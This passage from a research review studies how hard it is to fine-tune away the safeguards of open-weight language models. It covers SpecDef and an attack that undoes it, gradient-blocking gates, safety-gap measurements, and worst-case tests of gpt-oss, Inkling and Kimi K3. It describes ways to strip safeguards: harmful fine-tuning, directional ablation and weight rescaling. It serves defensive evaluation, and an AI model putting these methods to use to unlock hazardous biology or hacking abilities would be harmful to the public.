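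In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues present a method based on this idea, called Spectral Deformation (SpecDef). A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of its main directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α and inserts a new layer that divides by α. For example, if the largest singular value is 3 and α is 10,000, the altered matrix stretches that direction by 30,000 and the new layer shrinks it by 10,000, which restores the original 3. The model's outputs stay the same, but the curvature is much sharper.

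Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. In the main test, the researchers took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through unlearning and altered the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Without SpecDef, the model relearned enough to score above 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, training wrecked the model at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. Each earlier defence in the comparison failed at one or more learning rates. For instance, a model trained with TAR scored above 60 per cent after 66 steps.

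The researchers tried three training methods that might cope better because they adapt to curvature. The best, Muon, still worked at an α of 1,000 but failed at 100,000.

SpecDef blocks harmless as well as harmful fine-tuning, and setting α too low can help the attacker. In one test, harmful fine-tuning took an average of 293 steps on the unaltered model but 33 with α at 1,000, although at least one of the three runs became unstable.

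The proof behind SpecDef gives a minimum for the sharpest curvature, but that minimum depends on how well the inflated directions line up with neighbouring parts of the network, and it can be zero if they are at right angles. The researchers therefore suggest choosing α and the layers by experiment. The proof also covers only attackers who train the model as released.

### The cost of undoing SpecDef

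Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who notices the inserted layers can multiply each one into its neighbour and recover the original matrices. Because a defender might find a way to hide the compensation, the researchers also looked for an attack that would work against any method based on inflated singular values.

Let M be the largest singular value among a model's n weight matrices. Their theorem states that an attacker can reduce it to

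M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, without changing the model's outputs. The attacker replaces each matrix with k matrices whose product is the original, and shares the stretching equally among them. With M at 10,000 and k at 4, no matrix has to stretch anything by more than 10, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. This takes three new layers for each original one, or 3n in all. The defender gains little by raising M further. Squaring it to 100 million only doubles k to 8, so the attacker needs 7n new layers to get back down to 10.

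The experiments followed this pattern. When SpecDef altered one layer of the Llama model, adding one layer made training work again at an α of 100,000, and adding three did so at a billion. Undoing SpecDef throughout a small model, SmolLM2-360M, multiplied its parameter count by about four at an α of 100,000 and by ten at 10 million. Memory use rose from 1.6 to as much as 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That is a minor expense for a model this small, but making a leading open-weight model ten times larger would require more computing power than many people have.

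The theorem assumes a feed-forward network. The companion result, that only the weight matrices can make the curvature arbitrarily sharp, also assumes bounded inputs and activation functions without steep slopes. The researchers argue that transformers, the usual design for language models, come close enough to meeting these assumptions. The theorem limits singular values, not recovery time, so the evidence that training becomes fast again comes from the experiments.

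It also applies only to defences that work by sharpening curvature. The paper sometimes describes its scope as any method that maximises the time needed for harmful training, but in its own measurements, models defended with TAR, RepNoise and similar methods have ordinary singular values. Those defences seem to make the error unusually flat in the directions that harmful training would take, and sharpening the curvature a little can undo this. The researchers used SpecDef as an attack, with α at only 10. An RMU-treated model that had failed to reach 60 per cent on the biology questions in 510 steps then reached it in 23, and a RepNoise model reached it in 26.

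### When a bound doesn't prove slowness

Some defences rely on a standard theorem about errors shaped like a single bowl. Let κ be the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the shallowest. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent satisfies

(distance to the minimum after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × (starting distance)².

If κ is 1,000, up to 90 per cent of the squared distance may remain after 100 steps. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* points out that the theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance remaining, so a large κ does not guarantee a slow attack. For example, κ is 1,000 for the error ½(1,000x² + y²), but one step from x = 1 and y = 0 with a learning rate of 1/1,000 lands exactly on the minimum.

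The same paper derives a lower limit, which is what a certificate needs. For very small learning rates it has the form

gap after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting gap − G,

where the gap is how far the error is above its minimum, and G grows with the squared gradients met during the attack. A defender therefore needs small harmful gradients as well as a large κ. This still isn't a certificate for a language model. The derivation requires a single bowl, and language models have far more complicated errors. G also depends on the gradients at every step of the attack, while the defender can only shape the error around the released weights.

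*Safety Anchor* (2026) proves that if a defence blocks training along some set of directions, a randomly chosen direction outside the set will almost certainly still let the attacker reduce the harmful error. The proof covers only a small first step, so it doesn't show that the attacker will reach the goal, but in the paper's experiments the attack did restore harmful abilities.

### Why removing information isn't enough

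Rosati and colleagues show that the amount of harmful information left in a model can't serve as a general basis for certifying that the model resists fine-tuning, because recovery time also depends on how the weights implement the model's function.

A gradient step changed the product roughly in proportion to the sum of the weights' squares in the earlier example, where two weights affected a model only through their product. Let f = uv, with u = α and v = 1/α, so f is 1 for every α. The sum of squares, α² + α⁻², is 2 when α is 1 and about 9.1 when α is 3, so the second model learns about 4.6 times as fast at first. Suppose the attacker wants f to be 2, the error is ½(f − 2)², the learning rate η is 0.01 and ε is 0.005. The recovery time is 73 steps for α = 1 and 24 for α = 3, though the two models behave identically and contain the same information before training. With α at 1,000, the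 same learning rate would make training unstable, much as SpecDef does.

The attacker could make the model with α = 1 learn faster just by raising the learning rate. Such differences in learning speed may disappear once an attacker has searched for good settings, so slow learning at one learning rate doesn't guarantee resistance either.

The researchers trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news stories into categories and then made it unlearn two of them. In one run, it took 280 steps to relearn those categories. It took 25 after the same kind of rescaling that sped up learning in the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. The highest of the three learning rates they tried worked best in both cases, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap.

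Removing all the information does not force every version of a model to relearn slowly, as another example shows. The input x is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer is x. The model outputs ax, and the developer releases it with a = 0. It then outputs 0 for every input, so the mutual information between its output and the right answer is zero. But the error is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct.

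Filtering the training data can produce this situation too. If a second weight handles a useful task and the filtered data trains only that weight, the first weight stays at 0 and contains no information about the excluded data. One fine-tuning step still restores the first weight without affecting the useful task. Any certificate based only on the amount of information would have to cover this model, so at zero information it could never guarantee that recovery takes more than one step.

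Zero information is also compatible with very slow recovery. A model that outputs abx recovers in one step from a = 0 and b = 1, but never recovers by gradient descent from a = 0 and b = 0, because both gradients are zero. Someone who can edit the weights could still set b to 1.

A model's weights can also retain information after the behaviour it produced has faded. Suppose a developer trains a single weight once towards either +1 or −1, and then many times towards 0. The weight shrinks, so the model's output barely shows what it learned, but the weight's sign still matches the original target. Moving the harmful example to a different point in training changes the recovery time but not the amount of information in the weights.

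The proof needs only one counterexample, and the one it uses is very easy because the input reveals the answer. It doesn't show that a filtered language model recovers quickly, or that filtering is useless. A working certificate would need a limit on how much progress an attacker can make at every step, even as training changes the model's internal features. It would also have to account for the learning rates an attacker can choose and the rescalings they can do with little compute. Rosati and colleagues leave finding such a limit as an open problem.

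### Protecting part of the model

A guarantee might be easier if the attacker couldn't change every weight. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing a model with most of its weights open and a small protected gate after its last main layer. The gate lets text through as usual but blocks the training signal that comes from harmful examples.

It multiplies the activations h (a row of numbers) by

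s = hWhᵀ,

where W picks out directions that the developer's own harmful examples don't use. For those examples hW is close to zero, and so is the gradient passing back through the gate, because every term in it contains hW or its mirror image hWᵀ. Another layer then works out s from the gate's output and divides by it, to restore h. If W keeps only the second coordinate and h is (3, 2), then s is 4 and the gate produces (12, 8). Applying W to that output gives 8² = 64, whose cube root is 4, so the next layer can divide by 4 and return (3, 2). If hW is exactly zero, this fails because the gate has erased h. In practice, the activations rarely fall exactly at zero, and the gate simply blocks the gradient whenever hW is small enough relative to h.

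In one test, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 1 to 74 per cent without the gate and left it at 1 per cent with the gate. The gate prevented any increase in the other five tests too. But in every test the developer had used the attacker's examples to build or calibrate the gate and had set it to block all of them, so no training signal got through and the model could hardly have changed. On the hardest dataset, this strict setting also blocked 21 per cent of harmless examples for a Qwen model and 31 per cent for the Llama model. When Huang and colleagues let some unfamiliar harmful examples through, the gate usually kept working after small updates, but large ones could break it.

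The scheme assumes that the attacker can't delete, bypass or replace the gate. An attacker who has downloaded ordinary weights could easily delete it, and since the second layer cancels the effect of the first, removing both leaves a fully working model. The researchers suggest encrypting the protected part or merging it with neighbouring computations, but they haven't tested a finished version of either.

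Rosati and colleagues also suggest that conventional security methods might provide a guarantee. They name hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running; functional encryption, which lets someone compute a particular result from encrypted data without seeing the data; and model compilation. They offer no construction or cost estimate for any of them. Open weights are meant to let people inspect and change a model, and a method that worked would take away some of that freedom.

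The remaining option is to restrict which attackers a certificate covers. SpecDef could help prevent accidental loss of safeguards, because a well-meaning developer has no reason to search for the inserted layers, but it would also keep that developer from fine-tuning the model. A certificate could also cover only deliberate attackers with limited skill or computing budgets. Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch or copy the released one by distillation, since no change to the released weights would stop them from building their own.

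## How dangerous is the model once its safeguards are gone?

A model without safeguards is only as dangerous as its abilities make it, and its abilities have little to do with how easily an attacker removed the safeguards. A small model that answers every question about explosives but gets most of the answers wrong would be little help to someone building a bomb.

Refusal tests don't measure these abilities either. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares six open-weight models, including its own Inkling. All six scored between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent on StrongREJECT, a refusal test reported here so that higher scores are safer, but between 51 and 83 per cent on a test of practical work at a computer's command line. Models with nearly equal refusal scores can therefore differ greatly in how useful they would be to an attacker once their safeguards are gone.

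### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, present software that removes a model's safeguards and measures what the model can then do. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on hazardous questions × rate of compliance with harmful requests.

The safety gap is this score after the safeguards are removed minus the score before. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of hazardous questions correctly, and fine-tuning raises its compliance from 5 to 95 per cent. Its score rises from 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, a gap of 0.63. The same attack on a model that gets 30 per cent right would raise its score from 0.015 to 0.285, a gap of 0.27. Even that overstates the weaker model's knowledge, since guessing alone would get 25 per cent of the questions right.

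The toolkit measures accuracy on the WMDP questions, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. It measures compliance on 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, using the StrongREJECT grader to judge whether the model complied. It doesn't check whether those answers are correct, because publishing an answer key would be a security risk. Multiplying the two rates therefore assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the WMDP questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it is less accurate, the score is too high.

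They fine-tuned five Llama models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which took 8 to 24 training steps. The table gives the biology results, with scores and gaps calculated from the published rates.

| Llama model | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
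| 3B | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The score after fine-tuning rises with every increase in model size. The gap between the scores before and after fine-tuning narrows at 70B only because the released 70B model already complied with 18 per cent of the requests. The other released models all scored close to zero, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the growth in dangerous ability. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, which fits the evidence that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge intact.

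The larger models scored higher partly because they had more knowledge and partly because the same kind of training made them comply more often. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy after the attack rose by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance by a factor of about 1.4.

The score also depends heavily on the attack. Directional ablation made the 8B model comply with 98 per cent of the biology requests, giving it a score of 0.73. That is higher than the fine-tuned 405B model's score, although the larger model knows more. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't produce a good ablated version of the 405B model, so a better attack would probably give it a much higher score. Fine-tuning also damaged the smaller models. An AI judge's rating of the 8B model's answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70 after fine-tuning, but only to 0.92 after ablation. For the 405B model,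 fine-tuning lowered the rating from 0.97 to 0.92.

A model can have a small gap without being safe. As released, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion weights) complied with 74 per cent of the biology requests, so it had hardly any safeguards to remove. Training it on the 51 examples lowered both its compliance and its accuracy, which made its gap about −0.15. The score after an attack is therefore a better guide to danger than the gap, which measures how much a test of the released model would miss.

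Someone could also unlock these abilities by accident. Training the 8B Llama model on 1,000 safe answers, many of them refusals of harmful requests, raised its compliance on biology from 0 to 86 per cent. This was more than the 51 harmful examples achieved, and a much larger effect than Wang and colleagues found for ordinary harmless fine-tuning.

### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

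An attacker could go further and train a model to be better at the dangerous task. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch.

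The researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that is rewarded. Rewarding compliance with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. For biology, they added specialised material and practice using a web browser. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 security competition challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text.

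They compared the results with three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below the level it calls High. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The training made gpt-oss much better at several biology tests. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had made training material specifically for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse than o3 on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological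 risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved very little. Its score on professional-level competition challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Its failures were mostly general, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon, and more practice at hacking didn't fix them.

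Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. That suggests a cheap attack might have produced much of the same dangerous capability as the expensive one. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets used in pretraining, but this seems to have made little difference. After similar training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way.

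OpenAI's researchers conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The comparison probably overstates how much more dangerous gpt-oss is than other open-weight models, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the others or give them the same tools. That bias supports the conclusion that the release adds little risk, but the comparison doesn't show how dangerous gpt-oss could become with a better attack.

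### The tests of Inkling

Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model with reported harmful fine-tuning tests from before its release. Thinking Machines has reported such a test for Inkling, which it released in July 2026 and describes as below the frontier. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Even compressed, it needs at least 600 gigabytes of GPU memory to run, so an attacker would need far more hardware than for a model with 8 billion weights.

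*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks involving hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered models were comparable to existing open-weight models and gave no new help with these tasks, so the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in the same two areas.

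These results are harder to assess than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines' statement and model card give no scores for the altered models and no budget for the fine-tuning. The test also seems to have been narrower, since the company describes training the models to comply but doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking. Such training appeared to add little to gpt-oss, a much smaller model from 2025, but a more capable model might gain more from it.

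### What government institutes found in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested how well leading open-weight models can hack. Their main reports don't describe fine-tuning or editing the models to remove safeguards, but the safeguards mostly didn't interfere with the tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it answered after the request was repeated a few times.

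For these models and tasks, the safety gap is probably small because the released models already help with hacking. The gap may be larger for biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some sensitive questions, though fewer than American models' safeguards did. A test that leaves the safeguards on would understate the danger more in biology than in hacking.

AISI gave the models 70 hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

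Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then did better, reaching step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models did so in six and seven. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

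The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when the tests took place, but TechInformed reports that it has since done so.

Open-weight models have clearly improved at hacking since OpenAI's study, in which neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated network without hints. The AISI study used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But it found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026, all newer than o3. So OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss can't be assumed to hold for today's open-weight models. The AISI study covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how much these models have improved in biology.

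AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot has since reduced the offensive hacking skills of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ahead of a planned release of its weights. Testing the model as released would show how much weaker it had become at hacking, but finding out whether an attacker could restore the skill would require fine-tuning it.

### What a tester can miss

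The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats harmful fine-tuning tests as necessary before release, because tests that only prompt a model give a lower limit on what it can do. Fine-tuning tests also give only a lower limit, though usually a higher one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes rigorously estimating the worst case under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

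Wallace and colleagues list several ways their attack may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, whereas other researchers have had better results by dividing an attack among several AI agents. They also didn't continue pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker with good private data could improve on all of this without a larger computing budget.

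Attackers can also spend more on computing when they use the model. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level hacking challenges at least once. That many failures might expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching a downloaded program for flaws. Attempts are also getting cheap, and AISI estimates that a full-length attempt to attack its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

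Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that an attacker can use the outputs of a safeguarded frontier model to help train an open model in a dangerous skill. The capabilities an attacker can get from a released model therefore depend partly on which other models are available.

Some features of the tests exaggerate the danger instead. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Most of OpenAI's biology tests cover individual steps toward a weapon, so a model could pass them without being able to guide someone through the whole process.

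The attacker in OpenAI's study was also far more capable than most people who download a model. The researchers used the company's best training methods, and building some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated attackers. A lone amateur could probably do less with gpt-oss than OpenAI did, but a government weapons programme with its own experts and unpublished data might be able to do more.

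## Is the cheaply reachable set a usable safety metric?

The cheaply reachable set is a usable safety metric if testers specify which attackers they mean and also measure what the altered models can do. It works badly as a single score, because changing one attack setting can change the result severalfold. There is also no standard procedure. Casper and colleagues note that some studies count tokens, while others count steps, compute or effort.

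### Testing what a model can become

Attack cost takes into account the altered versions of a model that an ordinary safety test leaves out. It also reflects bad behaviour in the original, since a model that is already harmful enough has an attack cost of zero. It can reveal differences that prompts miss, too. Lee and colleagues, for example, found hidden knowledge of Korean by fine-tuning models with almost identical outputs.

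Che and colleagues argue that tampering with a model's weights is a useful test even if the weights stay private. A tester can't try every prompt, so the worst answer found is only a lower limit on how bad the answers can get. Engineers handle a similar problem by testing a structure under heavier loads than it should ever carry, and changing a model's weights could serve the same purpose.

To test this, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn hazardous biology with eight different methods and saved eight versions from each. They also included a TAR model that its developers had released, for a total of 65 models. They ran 11 attacks on each model and recorded how far its WMDP biology score rose. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six altered activations, pruned weights or fine-tuned the model for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples.

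On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI then contributed a prompt attack that the researchers working on the defences had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models. In a parallel experiment on nine versions of Llama 3, most of them trained to refuse, fine-tuning also tended to beat the prompt attacks.

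Tampering therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt could achieve, but the estimate was sometimes far too high. The model with the best balance of unlearning and utility scored 26 per cent before any attack, 28 per cent after the best prompt attack and 66 per cent after the best tampering attack. A company that keeps its weights private would learn little from the tampering score about what its customers' prompts could achieve.

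The estimate can also err in the other direction. The original Llama model scored 75 per cent after the best prompt attack and 71 per cent after the best tampering attack. All 65 models descend from that one model, so they are much weaker evidence than 65 unrelated models would be.

### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

Developers can use attack cost in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Some safety cases rest on an inability argument, which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines as an argument that a model could not carry out a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing stood in its way. The alternative is to argue that safeguards will stop a model that has the ability.

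The strongest form of the inability claim is that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses this claim as an example and cites refusal training as support. Refusal training can't support the claim for an open-weight model, because a little fine-tuning or editing can remove the refusals. The claim needs evidence of what the model can do after someone has tried to bring out its abilities.

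Setting a budget B makes the claim testable. The developer has to show that no model in R(θ, B) reaches the harm threshold φ by building the most dangerous version it can within B. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes this kind of argument. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests by Wallace and colleagues and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI describes its standard as testing "a reasonable range" of the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, which is a much weaker claim than "regardless of how it is modified".

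There is no agreed standard for how hard the developer should try. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes roughly as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. The paper acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved further, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Trying harder than any likely attacker would be safer, but the paper argues that this would be a poor use of the effort available for safety work.

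### What testers have to fix first

An attack cost can't be interpreted until the tester has chosen which changes to allow, a unit, a harm threshold, a utility limit and how much to search. If the tester allows only fine-tuning, a model can look robust even though directional ablation removes its refusals. The choice of unit matters about as much as the choice of allowed changes.

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
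|---|---|---|
| Training steps | The length of one fine-tuning run | Edits without training, and the number of examples in each step |
| Examples | How much harmful material the attacker needs | Compute, and how hard the material is to find |
| FLOP | Computation, whatever the hardware | Data and skill |
| Money | Compute, data and labour together | Nothing in principle, but prices change |
| Bits | How much the attacker has to add to the model | The search for the right bits |

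Training steps are the most common unit and probably the worst. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful reinforcement learning, reports that earlier studies typically run 250 steps when fine-tuning all the weights and 2,000 to 2,500 when using LoRA. Its own reinforcement-learning attack takes 100 steps but uses a comparable number of GPU-hours to those longer attacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that batch sizes, text lengths and data differ so much between papers that comparing step counts gives only a rough picture. The counts they collected also show how long each attack ran, which can be much longer than it needed to succeed.

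In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring attack effort in FLOP. The count doesn't depend on the GPU or the software, it puts very different attacks on one scale, and anyone can convert it into energy, time or money for particular hardware. They studied attacks that only change the prompt, but the argument also applies to fine-tuning.

In one of their comparisons, which of two attacks ranks as stronger depends on whether effort is counted in tries or in computing operations. Against a version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt succeeded on 75 per cent of requests within ten tries, while fixed prompt templates succeeded on 67 per cent. But to succeed on half the requests, rewriting took an average of 80 trillion operations per request, and the templates took 41 trillion.

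FLOP is a poor measure of an attack's cost when data is the bottleneck. The hazardous-biology material for WMDP cost far more to produce than the compute used in any attack on it. For that kind of danger, a report should also give the cost in money, listing data and labour separately.

The harm threshold is hard to apply across studies, even when they use the same 0-to-1 scale. In *A Few Steps Further*, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 0.528 on StrongREJECT after the longest attack, while undefended models of similar size reached 0.86 to 0.90 in TamperBench. The studies used different requests, attacks and versions of the grader. With φ at 0.7, the Llama model would never count as harmful, while all the TamperBench models would. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models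 can give incoherent answers to harmful requests and that automatic graders are unreliable on such answers.

The choice of utility limit, ρ, can decide whether an attack counts as a success. *A Few Steps Further* attacked a Zephyr model protected by CTRAP, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The harm score rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while average accuracy on four ability tests fell from 0.574 to 0.501. The model kept 87 per cent of its utility, so the attack succeeds if ρ is 0.85 and fails if ρ is 0.9. It would also be better to measure the loss from the undefended model, because otherwise a defence that damages the model before release, as TAR did in TamperBench, makes the limit easier for the attacker to meet.

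### One learning rate or five

How much to search is the easiest of these choices to get wrong. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned protected models at five learning rates and counted the steps until each scored above 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. The table shows averages over three runs for three of their models.

| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
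|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | not after 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| RMU | not after 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| No defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would report that TAR withstands more than 510 steps. At that point the TAR model scored 30.7 per cent, barely above the 29 per cent it started with, so the defence would look almost perfect. The tester would also judge RMU to be as strong as TAR. But the attacker chooses the rate, so the relevant figure is the lowest in each row, which is 66 steps for TAR, 23 for RMU and 10 for the undefended model, which also needed some training to pass 60 per cent. TAR therefore made this attack about 6.6 times as long, and RMU 2.3 times.

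Even 66 steps is an upper limit. The three TAR runs at the highest learning rate varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 25 steps, so at least one took fewer steps than the average. Some models might also have needed fewer steps at learning rates above those tested. The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* hadn't reached 60 per cent after 510 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁵, but took 126 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the highest rate in the test.

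An attacker who doesn't know the best rate has to pay for some failures. Running all five rates to the end on the TAR model would take

510 + 126 + 76 + 66 + 66 = 844 steps.

A more sensible attacker would try the rates in random order and give up on each after 130 steps. Treating the averages as exact, four of the five rates succeed within that limit, after 83.5 steps on average, and there is a one in five chance of wasting 130 steps on the lowest rate first. The expected cost is

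83.5 + 0.2 × 130 = 109.5 steps.

So the number of steps for the same model is 66, about 110 or 844, depending on what the attacker knows and how well they search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this distinction for prompts that get round refusals. It estimates one dollar cost for an attacker who screens each candidate prompt on a few samples before testing it fully, and another for an attacker who runs the full test every time.

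The learning rate is only one of many settings an attacker can change. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests four defences that train against a simulated attacker, changing one part of the real attack at a time. The changes were using different harmful data, raising the learning rate (e.g. from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³), and rescaling the attention weights without changing the model's outputs. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the protected model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. Most of these tests used image models, but the paper also tests one defence on three language models. Tests that stay close to the defender's simulated attack can therefore greatly overstate how difficult an attack is.

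### Objections to the metric

Attacks give only an upper limit on the effort needed to remove a model's safeguards, so the metric can prove that a model is unsafe against an attacker with given resources, but not that it is safe. Computer security has much the same problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare their approach with the work factor, the computing an adversary needs to break a system, and for most ciphers that figure is based on the best known attack. Cryptographers have attacked the main ciphers for decades, but this field is young, and most tamper-resistant training methods date from 2024 or later.

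To check whether they stopped an attack too early, testers can double its length and see whether it does more harm. *A Few Steps Further* recommends this check, which comes from earlier research on adversarial attacks. If the longer attack does more harm, the first result was a poor estimate. A certificate would remove the problem, but nobody has one that holds when attackers can freely alter the weights.

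Another worry is that attack cost depends on how the weights happen to implement a model, as the rescaling experiments showed. If a trivial rewrite can make a model learn faster, the number might say more about the rewrite than about the model. The best reply is that the definition already takes the minimum over every allowed change, so testers should allow rescaling too. Suppose that turning model θ₁ into an equivalent model θ₂ costs r, and that turning it back costs the same. Anyone who can attack θ₂ can attack θ₁ by converting it first, so the attack costs c satisfy

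c(θ₁) ≤ r + c(θ₂),

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The costs can therefore differ by at most r. If fine-tuning takes three hours on θ₁ and one hour on θ₂, and the conversion takes a minute, then the attack cost of θ₁ is at most 61 minutes. Two testers who start from different versions would get nearly the same answer, provided both look for the best rescaling.

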